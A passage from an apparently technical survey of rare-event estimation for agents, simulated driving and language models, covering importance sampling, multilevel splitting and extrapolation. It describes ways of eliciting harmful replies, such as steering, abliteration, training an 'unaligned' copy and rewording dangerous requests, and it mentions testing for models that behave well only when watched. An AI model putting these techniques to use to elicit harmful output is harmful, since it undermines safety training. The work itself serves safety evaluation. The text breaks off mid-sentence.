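If there is no graded score, an earlier, less reliable version of the system can provide the failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested this at DeepMind on a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. A typical humanoid, fully trained over about 300,000 episodes, fell once in 110,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues argued that the cross-entropy method would need far more episodes than training had used to collect enough falls. Agents from earlier in training fell much more often, so the team used the training records to train a neural network to predict from the starting conditions whether an agent would fail.

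To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions from p and ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, they drew conditions from p and accepted each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. This gives the square-root rule without having to write down q. The table shows the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, and the number needed to estimate the rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability.

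| Task | Naive sampling | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, find a failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Car, estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid, find a failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Humanoid, estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

Finding a failure took far fewer episodes than measuring the failure rate, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind. Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against millions of episodes drawn by ordinary random sampling. This check is stronger evidence that the estimates cover every kind of failure than a small standard error within the weighted sample would be.

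The approach depends on weak and strong agents failing in related ways. The predictor doesn't have to get the overall failure rate right, since multiplying every predicted risk by the same factor leaves the proposal unchanged. But if the final agent fails under conditions that its predecessors handled well, the predictor will give those conditions a low risk, and a sample of ordinary size will usually underestimate the failure rate. Replaying the conditions that had caused failures in training was often efficient too, but for one humanoid it found no failures. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running naive sampling alongside the predictor, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

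### Simulated traffic

Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem of rare failures. Liu and Feng consider it especially hard when a scene has many variables (*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, 2024). O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a simulated stretch of highway in California (*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, 2018). They trained models of human drivers on recorded traffic, and the proposal could change about 500 variables covering the cars' starting positions, speeds and driving styles. Their graded score was the shortest time to a collision during a run, and each round kept the worst 1% of runs.

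The proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as naive sampling. For an event with a probability of roughly one in 100,000, 100,000 weighted runs gave a standard error of 8.9 in a million, compared with 14.1 in a million for as many naive runs. But the search had taken another 500,000 runs. Using all 600,000 runs for naive sampling would have reduced the standard error to about 4.5 in a million. In a later test with a camera-based driving system, the search took only 20,000 runs, and the method outperformed naive sampling even when those runs were counted.

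The choice of score affected which accidents the search found. O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the centre of the car. This gives sideswipes lower values than front or rear collisions, so the events they ranked most dangerous included many sideswipes.

Changing hundreds of variables at once also makes the weights uneven. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) instead made sparse changes to otherwise natural traffic. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained the surrounding cars to choose when to make a dangerous move. At every other moment the cars follow the natural distribution, so those moments contribute a ratio of exactly 1 to the weight. The training discarded steps with no real chance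 of a crash, which made up 99.3% of all steps in one experiment.

In simulated 400-metre drives, crashes occurred in 0.32% of tests in the altered traffic, compared with 1.58 in 10 million in natural traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the tests. Reaching the same precision took 190 million tests in natural traffic and about 91,000 in the altered traffic, or about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the altered traffic, so uneven weights removed about nine-tenths of the potential gain. These counts exclude training, but the same altered traffic also made tests of a second driving system about 1,000 times faster without being retrained.

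One version of the training collected its data from the same proposal it was improving. Crashes became more frequent, but the weighted crash rate came out too low. Collecting the data from a fixed proposal solved the problem. The team later tested a real car on a track while feeding its computer simulated traffic.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighted simulation as one half of an independent safety assessment. The other half resembles a driving test with set scenarios, and neither half requires access to the car's software. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects cases from recorded driving that are representative but still include risky situations. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures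 in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two learned searches found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where naive simulation had found none. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar rare-event methods and see the large number of variables in a scenario as a key limitation.

### What known input probabilities provide

In all these experiments, the researchers could compute the input distribution p or sample from it. They could therefore weight an input that no one had ever recorded, and check the result by brute force if they could do enough runs. A search over natural prompts can also find failures, but the tester has no exact weight to give them.

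Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model as the input distribution. A tester could train one on logged prompts and compute the probability of any new prompt from its tokens. The weights would be exact for prompts drawn from this model but only approximate for real users' prompts.

Traffic simulators have the same weakness, because their p also comes from a limited set of recordings. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are most useful when the traffic model is accurate, but they expect the search to find dangerous situations even when the model is inaccurate. A developer can fix the failures it finds without knowing how common they are.

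For some purposes, the input distribution p does not have to match deployment. Wu and Hilton describe a test to detect models that behave well only when they appear to be in training. The tester would choose a p that gives every possible deployment input some probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action under it. A result above zero would show that some input triggers the action.

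## Estimating rare outputs by sampling from a less safe model

A model may answer a particular prompt safely thousands of times and then fail. To measure this risk, the tester has to keep the prompt c fixed, rather than search over prompts, and estimate the model's failure rate on it, r(c). One way is to sample replies from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, and weight each reply y by p(y|c)/q(y|c), where p is the original model and q is the altered copy. The tester can calculate this weight exactly from the two models' token probabilities, without any record of real traffic.

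Suppose the original model opens its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 99.99% of the time and otherwise complies. The altered copy complies half the time, and after the opening word the two models behave identically. Every harmful reply then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. A sample of 1,000 replies from the copy contains about 500 harmful ones, which gives an estimate of one in 10,000 with a relative standard error of about 3%. Sampling directly from the original model would take 10 million replies to reach the same precision.

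Suppose one in 100,000 of the original model's replies opens with a refusal and then gives the instructions anyway. The altered copy writes such replies half as often as the original, so 1,000 draws will almost certainly contain none. The estimate stays at one in 10,000, although the true rate is 1.1 in 10,000. That error is small. But if the original complied at the opening word only once in 10 million replies, the replies that the sample missed would make up 99% of its failures.

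The probabilities also have to match the deployed product's sampling settings. Many products lower the temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely, or rule out very unlikely tokens. Either can greatly change the probability of a rare failure, so an estimate made at one setting does not apply to another.

### Steering a copy towards harmful replies

Angell and colleagues made their altered copies by steering, which shifts a model's internal activations in a direction associated with the failure. A stronger shift makes harmful replies more common, but it also moves q further from p and makes the weights more uneven. They therefore used two adjustments to bring q back towards p.

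The first adjustment is mixing, which draws each token from a blend of the two models, with a share α from the original. Because the blending happens at every token, the upper limit on the weight grows with the length of the reply. With α at 0.5, the limit is about a million for 20 tokens. The second adjustment is switching, in which the steered copy writes the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest. Tokens after the switch have the same probability under p and q, so they leave the weight unchanged.

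To choose the strength of the shift, the blend and the switching point, they adapted the cross-entropy method:

1. Take a tenth of the requests and draw replies to them, using randomly chosen settings for each reply.
2. Have the judge mark the harmful replies, and weight each one to undo the random choice of settings.
3. For every combination of settings on a grid, compute the weighted average of ln q over the harmful replies.
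4. Pick the combination with the highest average, and use it to draw new replies to every request.

Step 3 needs no new replies, because the tester can calculate how likely each existing reply would have been under other settings. Sampling new replies in step 4 avoids the bias that comes from reusing the ones used for tuning. For all five models, the chosen settings gave a smaller squared error than the other steering strengths tested.

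In the main experiment, the researchers used the same five models and 313 harmful requests as in their repeated-sampling test. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted replies with one from 10,000 naive replies, and most pairs agreed closely. Overall, the weighted estimates matched the naive ones with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 weighted replies were enough to estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000.

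The comparison is least informative for the rarest failures. One harmful reply in 10,000 samples is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.03 and 5.6 in 10,000, so the naive estimate is a weak reference at that level. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests for which the naive sample contained no harmful replies, which makes the remaining naive estimates too high on average. For example, a request with a true rate of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply in 10,000 samples, and if it does, the naive estimate is at least ten times too high.

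They also tested sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), two failures that can occur on harmless questions. On two models, with 20 leading questions for each failure, weighted sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer failure.

All of these tests used single replies from models that answer without reasoning first. The formula also applies to reasoning models, but the weight must include every token of the reasoning, even if the judge reads only the final answer. A thousand tokens of reasoning add a thousand factors to the weight, unless the tester switches back to the original model early.

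### How rewording changes a failure rate

Because estimating the failure rate for a single prompt takes little compute, researchers can compare many prompts. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around safety training. The rewordings often changed the failure rate by several orders of magnitude.

One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated failure rate of 1.3 in 10 million on the original wording and 28% on the worst rewording. For Phi-4 the rate rose from 9.3 in 10 million to 19%, and for Qwen2.5-7B from 2 in 10,000 to 45%.

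The highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high by chance, so the team checked the worst rewordings separately. For 100 of the requests, they sampled 100 ordinary replies to the original wording and 100 to the worst rewording. With Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original requests and 61% of the rewordings got at least one harmful reply. The shares rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The high rates are therefore real, but the very low ones are much less certain, because a few hundred weighted replies could miss a kind of harmful reply that the steered copy seldom writes.

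To estimate the overall failure rate μ, a tester therefore has to sample wordings as well as replies. If one in 26 users asked Phi-4 the xenophobia question in its worst wording, the average failure rate on that question would be at least 0.7%, thousands of times the rate on the original wording.

Angell and colleagues also used the estimates for a random 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest failure rate among the rest. If a share s of requests has a failure rate above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n more requests exceeds that threshold is 1 − (1 − s)^n. The predictions were accurate, but rewordings of the same request could fall on both sides of the split, which makes the task easier than predicting the highest rate among new requests.

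### Training the copy with a separate signal

The steering method can't be tuned without failures, because only harmful replies count in step 3. If a failure occurs once in a billion outputs, even the steered copies may produce none. Iterative Unalignment, Yang and colleagues' method, instead trains a copy of the model to increase a separate signal that is available before any failure occurs.

The signal S has to be differentiable, meaning it changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so that training can follow its slope. If the failure is that a certain token appears somewhere in the output, S is the log-probability the model gives that token, averaged over all positions, whether or not the model picks it. Even an output without the token therefore shows which parameter changes would make the token more likely. S does not depend on the yes-or-no definition f, which alone decides which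 outputs count in the final estimate.

Increasing S without restraint would concentrate the copy on a few easy ways of failing. Each training step therefore draws a batch of outputs from the current copy and adjusts the parameters to increase the average of

S(y) − λR(y).

R(y) is a penalty for moving away from the original model. It is the sum, over every position in the output, of the KL divergence of the copy's next-token probabilities from the original's, computed over the whole vocabulary. Yang and colleagues also tried computing a penalty on outputs from the original model, but those almost never contain a failure, so the penalty did little to control how the copy failed. Applying the penalty only to failures also worked badly, because the early steps contain no failures and so were not penalized.

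The right strength λ depends on the failure and changes during training. With too small a λ, the copy collapses onto a few outputs and the estimate comes out far too low. With too large a λ, failures stay rare. The method adjusts λ after each step according to the effective sample size of the batch, divided by the number of draws:

new λ = old λ × exp(η × (target ratio − observed ratio)).

If the weights become too uneven, the observed ratio drops below the target and λ rises. The small constant η sets how fast λ adjusts, and λ has a fixed minimum. Until failures make up 10% of a batch, the method uses the ratio for all outputs, with a target of 0.005. With batches of 128 outputs, this ratio can't fall below 1/128, or about 0.008, so λ can only fall during this phase. After that, the method uses the ratio for failures alone, with a target of 0.1. If the ratio in the sample were accurate,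 this target would correspond to a χ² of 9. But a batch can also have a high ratio because it lacks a whole class of failures, so Yang and colleagues treat the ratio as rough feedback, not proof of coverage.

### Why the signal needs recall more than precision

A low-precision signal is high for many outputs that are not failures, and a low-recall signal is low for some real failures. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A signal for the whole sequence would be hard to construct, but a signal for the delete command alone covers every such failure. It also covers harmless attempts to delete by agents without those permissions, but f removes them from the estimate afterwards.

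A signal that misses one kind of failure increases the number of draws needed far more than a signal that is merely less precise. In the earlier database example, half of the failures come from delete commands and half from faulty migration scripts. Suppose 20% of the copy's outputs are failures, split the same way. If a less precise signal lowers the failure rate to 10%, the tester needs 2.25 times as many draws for the same accuracy. If the signal misses scripts, so that they make up only one in 100,000 of the copy's failures, the tester needs about 31,000 times as many. The penalty cannot fix this, because it only limits how far the copy moves from the original model and has no information about the missed failures.

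It still matters to some extent how precisely the training signal matches the event. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained a copy of the model to produce the token "connect" and used it to estimate the rates of five related events. The error was smallest when the event was the appearance of that token. It was larger when the event also required tokens the signal did not cover, and when other tokens could replace "connect".

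### Results down to one in a billion

Checking an estimate of one in a billion to 10% accuracy by naive sampling would take about 100 billion outputs. Yang and colleagues avoided this by choosing a kind of failure whose probability can be measured with far fewer outputs, the appearance of a given token v. They drew ordinary outputs and, for each one, added up the probability of v at each position, stopping once v appeared. The expected value of this sum is exactly the probability that v appears in an output. Every output contributes to the estimate even if v never occurs in it, and about a million outputs gave reference rates accurate to around 1% for the rarest tokens. This shortcut makes an altered copy unnecessary for single tokens, but the experiment was meant to test the method for use on failures that have no shortcut.

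The tests covered 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Outputs were 10 to 50 tokens long. Most events were single tokens, with rates down to about one in a billion. Others required three tokens, or a score above a threshold from a simple profanity classifier. The table compares the number of draws needed on GPT-2 Small for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate. The last column also includes the time spent training the copy.

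| Event | Rate | Naive draws | Weighted draws | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 10-token output | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| One token, 50-token output | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three tokens in order | 1.25 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.7 in a million | 800,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
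| Three common tokens in order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |

For single tokens with rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the average overall saving in compute was more than 800-fold at every output length and accuracy level compared. In the last row, training made the method use about 60 times more compute than naive sampling. For single tokens, training took as long as generating roughly 50,000 ordinary outputs. By the rule of three, naive sampling needs about 3/μ draws to avoid an estimate of zero in 95% of runs, where μ is the output's rate, so training a copy saves compute only for rates below about 6 in 100,000.

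Events with several tokens were harder to estimate because they can happen in more ways. Three tokens can appear in six different orders, and when any order counts, the copy has to cover all of them. Real agent failures are probably more like these events than like single tokens. Gemma-2 also needed more weighted draws than GPT-2 Small for equally rare tokens (1,445 against 349). Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary may be the reason.

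They also measured the error with only 128 draws after training. For the 60 GPT-2 Small tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true rate, on average. This is impressive for so few draws, but it means that if the estimate were one in 100 million, the true rate could be as high as one in 7 million. The error is also larger than the training targets would suggest. If 30% of the draws were failures and their effective sample size ratio were 0.1, the relative standard error would be only about 50%. Some of the copies were probably missing failures absent from the training batches.

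The results do not yet show that the method works for serious failures in a large model. The signals in these experiments matched the events closely, and nobody has a comparable signal for a failure such as an agent deciding to steal data. Estimates for such failures would also be hard to verify, because there is no shortcut for calculating the true rate. Yang and colleagues call for more realistic test cases whose failure rates are known precisely.

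### Tilting the outputs with a Markov chain

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimate rare outputs without building an altered model. They start with a graded score φ(y) for complete outputs and sample from a tilted distribution, which favours high scores:

p_λ(y) = p(y) × exp(λφ(y))/Z(λ).

Here λ is the strength of the tilt, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative λ favours low scores. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so they use a Markov chain, a sequence in which each output is a modified version of the one before:

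1. Start with an ordinary output from the model.
2. Cut it at a random position and let the model write a new ending.
3. Keep the new version if λφ has increased. If it has decreased, keep the new version with probability exp(λ(φ_new − φ_old)), and otherwise return to the old one.
4. Repeat many times, strengthening the tilt in stages.

The original model writes every new ending, so its token probabilities cancel out of the rule in step 3, and the tester never has to see them. To recover the original distribution, the tester combines the outputs from all the tilts. If a share α_k of them comes from tilt λ_k, an output has the weight

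w(y) = 1/Σ_k [α_k exp(λ_k φ(y))/Z(λ_k)].

The Z values are unknown, but each is an average that the tester can estimate from the same weighted outputs, so they solve for all the Z values together. The technique comes from computational chemistry.

Dorman and colleagues applied this method to a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. They used two scores, a readability index that estimates the age needed to understand a text and the log-probability of the output. With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, the Markov chain reached outputs that were orders of magnitude rarer than any in the naive sample. Many of the least readable outputs were long repetitions of a syllable such as "ru", which nevertheless had a high probability under the model. Chains with a strong tilt tended to get stuck on such text. Doubling the number of steps changed some of the estimates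 for the rarest outputs by nearly 100%, so these estimates are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

Those tests had no independent reference for the rarest outputs. Yang and colleagues later ran the method on five of their single-token events. They used their own signal as the score and 38% more computing time than their own method needed. Rates in the table are per million outputs.

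| True rate | Iterative Unalignment: share of failures in sample | Estimate | Markov chain: share of failures in sample | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 616 | 62% | 619 | 0.10% | 600 |
| 11.5 | 17% | 7.5 | 0.007% | 7.4 |
| 1.8 | 31% | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 35% | 0.094 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.014 | 26% | 0.013 | 0 | 0 |

The chain found no failures for any event rarer than about one in 100,000, even though it could pass the usual convergence check. The problem is in step 2, where a random cut rarely falls near the start of an output. When it does, the model replaces nearly everything that gave the old version its high score, and the chain is likely to reject the change. The chain therefore seldom explores different openings.

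The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to the chain, because Yang and colleagues used the same tilts for every event, while Dorman and colleagues recommend adjusting them to the problem. The sample was also small, at 128,000 outputs per event. The tilts made the second token about six times as frequent as in ordinary outputs, and with the same increase the third token would have appeared only about once.

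### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Guide for the search | Failures needed to build the proposal | Lowest rate checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered copy | Activations and token probabilities | Contrasting examples | Yes, for choosing the settings | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Iterative Unalignment | Parameters and token probabilities | A differentiable signal | No | About 1 in a billion |
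| Markov chain | Outputs only | A graded score | No | About 1 in 100,000 |

The contrasting examples for steering do not have to be failures by the model under test. For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues used harmful and harmless prompts without any replies. Only choosing the settings requires real failures, so that step would be the first to stop working as failures became rarer.

Outside researchers who can use a model but not download it can run only the Markov chain, and only if their interface lets the model continue a partly written output. The method also cannot use a yes-or-no failure as its score, since the tilt needs a score that changes gradually. Dorman and colleagues propose a substitute such as the number of words that indicate unsafe text. For testers without access to the parameters, Angell and colleagues suggest looking for ways to build a proposal distribution from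 token probabilities and partly written replies alone.

If the definition of a failure changes after sampling, the importance weights for an altered copy's outputs remain correct, but the copy may almost never produce the newly included failures. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) draw every token from the original model rather than a separate proposal model, and give more continuations to promising partial outputs, so their samples still give an unbiased estimate under a new definition.

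## Splitting and extrapolation when reweighting is not enough

Reweighting gives poor estimates when the proposal almost never produces some of the failures that occur in deployment. Multilevel splitting and extrapolation avoid reweighting. Splitting draws samples from the original distribution and copies those that come closest to failing, assuming that a score shows how close each one is. Extrapolation measures the failure rate where failures are common and extends the trend to where they are rare, assuming the trend holds there.

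### Breaking a rare event into likelier steps

Suppose a score s(x) rises as a case gets closer to failure, and thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K lead up to the last one, which marks failure itself. A case that passes one threshold has passed all the lower ones, so

μ = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

Six factors of one in ten multiply to one in a million. The usual procedure chooses the thresholds as it goes:

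1. Draw 1,000 cases from p and score them.
2. Set the threshold so that the top 100 pass, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 cases again.
4. Make many small random changes to each copy with a Markov chain that follows p but rejects any change that takes the case below the threshold.
5. Return to step 2 until the threshold reaches failure, then multiply the fractions that passed.

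With N independent samples, the estimate of a single factor P has a relative variance of (1 − P)/(NP), which is 0.009 for P = 0.1 and N = 1,000. For a rate of one in a million, the relative variances of the six factors add up to about 0.054, so 6,000 samples give a final estimate with a relative standard error of about 23%. Naive sampling would need about 18 million samples to match it. Each tenfold drop in the rate adds one level and 1,000 samples, so a rate of one in a billion takes nine levels and 9,000 samples, with an error of 28%. Naive sampling would need about 12 billion samples for the same error.

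In practice the advantage is smaller, because every change in step 4 requires running the system again. Copies of the same survivor also remain similar unless the chain makes many changes, so a thousand copies contain less information than a thousand independent samples.

### Failures without warning

If the only available score is whether the case failed, there are no intermediate thresholds and splitting reduces to naive sampling. A score can also stop helping partway. Suppose failure has a probability of one in a million, and the score guides the search through two levels, each with a probability of one in ten, but doesn't help predict failure beyond that. The remaining step then has a probability of one in 10,000, and 1,000 samples at that step will contain no failure about 90% of the time.

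Mixed failures are more dangerous, because the tester still gets a plausible number. In the database example, risky commands may build up before a deletion, while the faulty migration scripts look routine until they run. If so, the sessions that survive each level will be those heading for a deletion, and nearly every run will miss the scripts and give an estimate of about half the true rate.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, argue that jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, have no natural score of this kind. They instead learn one from labelled examples, by measuring how close a case's internal representation lies to those of known failures. For misread handwritten digits, their average error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of splitting with a conventional score. The score that worked best on digits did poorly on jailbreaks, but another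 gave estimates within 2.6% of the reference rates on average. Those reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the agreement may be partly luck. The jailbreak estimates also relied on a correction,

P(jailbreak) = P(score above τ) × precision/recall,

with precision and recall measured on labelled data from the same distribution. A tester therefore needs examples of the failure beforehand, and the correction cannot account for kinds of failure that those examples lack.

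### Splitting over inputs

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier work had specified 500 properties the network should satisfy. Formal verification, which proves whether any violation exists, had found that 172 could be violated. The score measured how close an input came to violating the property. Splitting with 10,000 samples per level found violations of all 172, while naive sampling with 10 billion inputs missed eight of the rarest.

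A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for naive sampling. This 60-fold speedup is much smaller than the reduction in sample count, because each sample went through 1,000 random changes per level, which required about ten million network evaluations per level across all samples.

If no violation exists, the threshold never reaches failure, so the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues stop it once the running estimate drops below a chosen minimum, and report zero. They acknowledge that this can miss failures rarer than the minimum, which an attacker might still find.

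Text is harder to search in small steps because changing one word can alter a model's whole response. The method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* instead changes the model's final internal state, a list of 512 numbers. Its score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. The tests used the same small models, input distributions and range of token probabilities as Wu and Hilton's.

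Searches over inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and recombining internal states gave estimates that were too high. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. With roughly equal penalties for over- and underestimates, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with recombination on the two-layer model. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, recombination did better because it tended to overestimate.

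A tester who changes internal states directly no longer knows how often each state occurs. The method therefore fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the states that ordinary inputs produce and treats the rescaled coordinates as independent. On strings of hexadecimal characters, a poor fit in the tail led to some severe underestimates. The search may also reach states that no possible input can produce.

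In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting on models that they could access only by sending prompts and reading responses. They converted 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, using the vocabulary of a small open model, and made the small random changes to the numbers. They counted a response of at least 20,000 tokens as a failure, because it wastes computing power, and used the response's length as the score.

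For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the first three thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. A tenth of the prompts at each stage passed the threshold, and 33.5% of those that passed the third reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000. This took 3,700 responses, whereas naive sampling would need about 100,000 for the same precision if the copies were independent.

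Length is an unusually convenient score, because a response must pass 8,000 tokens before it can reach 20,000. In four checks against naive sampling, the average of five splitting runs fell inside the 95% interval each time, but Eshra and colleagues do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer failures. Building the prompts from a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore use the rates to compare models on the same artificial prompts, not to estimate how often failures would occur in deployment.

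### Splitting within an output

A tester can also copy a half-written output and let the model finish each copy differently. Liu and colleagues do this in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*:

1. Start N outputs with a weight of 1/N each, and let the original model write the first few tokens.
2. Sort the partial outputs into groups that seem to have similar chances of ending in failure.
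3. Give every group about the same number of places in the next round, and fill them by drawing from its outputs in proportion to their weights.
4. Divide the group's total weight equally among its new members, let the model continue, and return to step 2.
5. When the outputs are complete, add up the weights of the failures.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 partial outputs look harmless and 10 look suspicious. Each group gets 500 places, so the suspicious group's total weight of 0.01 is divided among 500 copies, at 0.00002 each. A failure among these copies adds a fiftieth as much to the estimated failure rate as it would in naive sampling, but there are 50 times as many chances to see one.

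The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, because the original model writes every token and step 4 preserves each group's weight. But its accuracy depends heavily on the grouping. In one experiment, a small model wrote children's stories, and a toxic story counted as a failure. The failure rate was 1.24 in 100,000, and each run had a budget of 14,336 samples.

| Grouping | Standard deviation of the estimate (per 100,000) | Efficiency relative to naive sampling |
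|---|---|---|
| None (naive sampling) | 2.9 | 1 |
| Random | 7.0 | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 4.8 | 0.38 |
| Model's internal state, then toxicity score | 2.0 | 2.16 |

Grouping by toxicity alone would need more than twice as many samples as naive sampling for the same accuracy. A story that later turns toxic usually opens like any other, so the early rounds copy and discard outputs almost at random. The model's internal state contains some information about where the story is heading, so Liu and colleagues group by it first and switch to the toxicity score later. But a similar combination that used only the latest token's internal state did no better than naive sampling. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation was larger than the rate.

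They also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with failure rates between 0.25% and 3.8% and 1,024 samples per run. The combined grouping came closer to the reference rates than steered proposals did, but for the two more common failures, its estimates varied between runs at least as much as naive estimates would have. The benefit was clearer when the definition of a toxic story changed after sampling. Lowering the toxicity threshold raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. The combined groupings estimated the new rate to within about 2% from the old samples, while the two proposal-based methods underestimated it by about 60%.

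### Extrapolating to more queries

Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst query will be when a model receives many more queries than its testers tried. For each test query c, they measure the failure rate r(c), which can be above zero even if no sampled answer fails. They then compute

ψ(c) = −ln(−ln r(c)).

Extreme value theory suggests that, under fairly general conditions, the highest values of ψ rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits a line to the ten highest values and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

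For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 fails once in a million tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 fails once in 10,000. Then −ln r has dropped by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If ψ follows a straight line, −ln r drops by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then fail about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60.

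The main test used queries written by a language model to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure rate among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Fitting a log-normal curve to all the queries gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten.

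In most of these tests, r(c) was the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which a tester can calculate without sampling. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted sampled answers that contained a telltale keyword, and its average error was only a factor of 1.5. But that test drew at most 500 answers per query, so it could measure only fairly high failure rates.

The forecast depends on only ten queries, and replacing a few of them can change it considerably. The test queries and the later queries also came from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, and Jones and colleagues leave the effect of such changes to future work.

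### Extrapolating between two models

The trend can also run from a less safe model to the one under test. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (May 2026), Pernice and Aranguri used Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" version of it, from which someone had removed the internal direction associated with refusing. They mixed the two models' logits at every token:

logits(α) = α × original + (1 − α) × abliterated.

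The mixture is the abliterated model at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as α rose, once the rate was below about 50%. The researchers therefore measured the rate at several values of α where compliance was common enough to count, fitted a line, and extended it to α = 1.

The 30-fold saving in the title of Pernice and Aranguri's paper is for ranking prompts. They took harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row and divided them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 tries. Their method separated the two groups as well as naive sampling did with up to 30 times as many outputs. Multiplying every estimate by ten would leave this result unchanged, so it does not show that the estimated rates are accurate. Importance sampling did worse than their method, but they used the abliterated model itself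 as the proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used to keep the weights even.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate the slope of such a line from a single point. Their method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), compares a model M with N, a version of M trained further to make a failure rarer. In their main example, Qwen3-8B learns to compare secret tokens with a function that always takes the same time. The failure is using an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret.

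For each possible next token u, d(u) = ln p_M(u) − ln p_N(u) measures how much the training reduced its probability. The amplified models are

p_α(u) ∝ p_M(u) × exp(α d(u)).

Setting α to −1 gives N, and 0 gives M. Larger values push the model further in the direction opposite to training, which makes failures common.

The method finds where to measure by drawing 128 unjudged outputs at each of a range of α values and computing their KL divergence from M, which gives a rough curve of how the failure rate rises. The measurement point, α*, is near the end of the stretch where the logarithm of that curve is straight, before it levels off.

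It then draws 1,024 new outputs at α* and has a judge label them. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of p_α(y) over all outputs y that are failures. Differentiating its logarithm gives

d ln P/dα = Σ [p_α(y)/P(α)] × d ln p_α(y)/dα.

The term in square brackets is the probability of y among failures, so the slope is the average of d ln p_α(y)/dα over the failures in the sample. For a single output,

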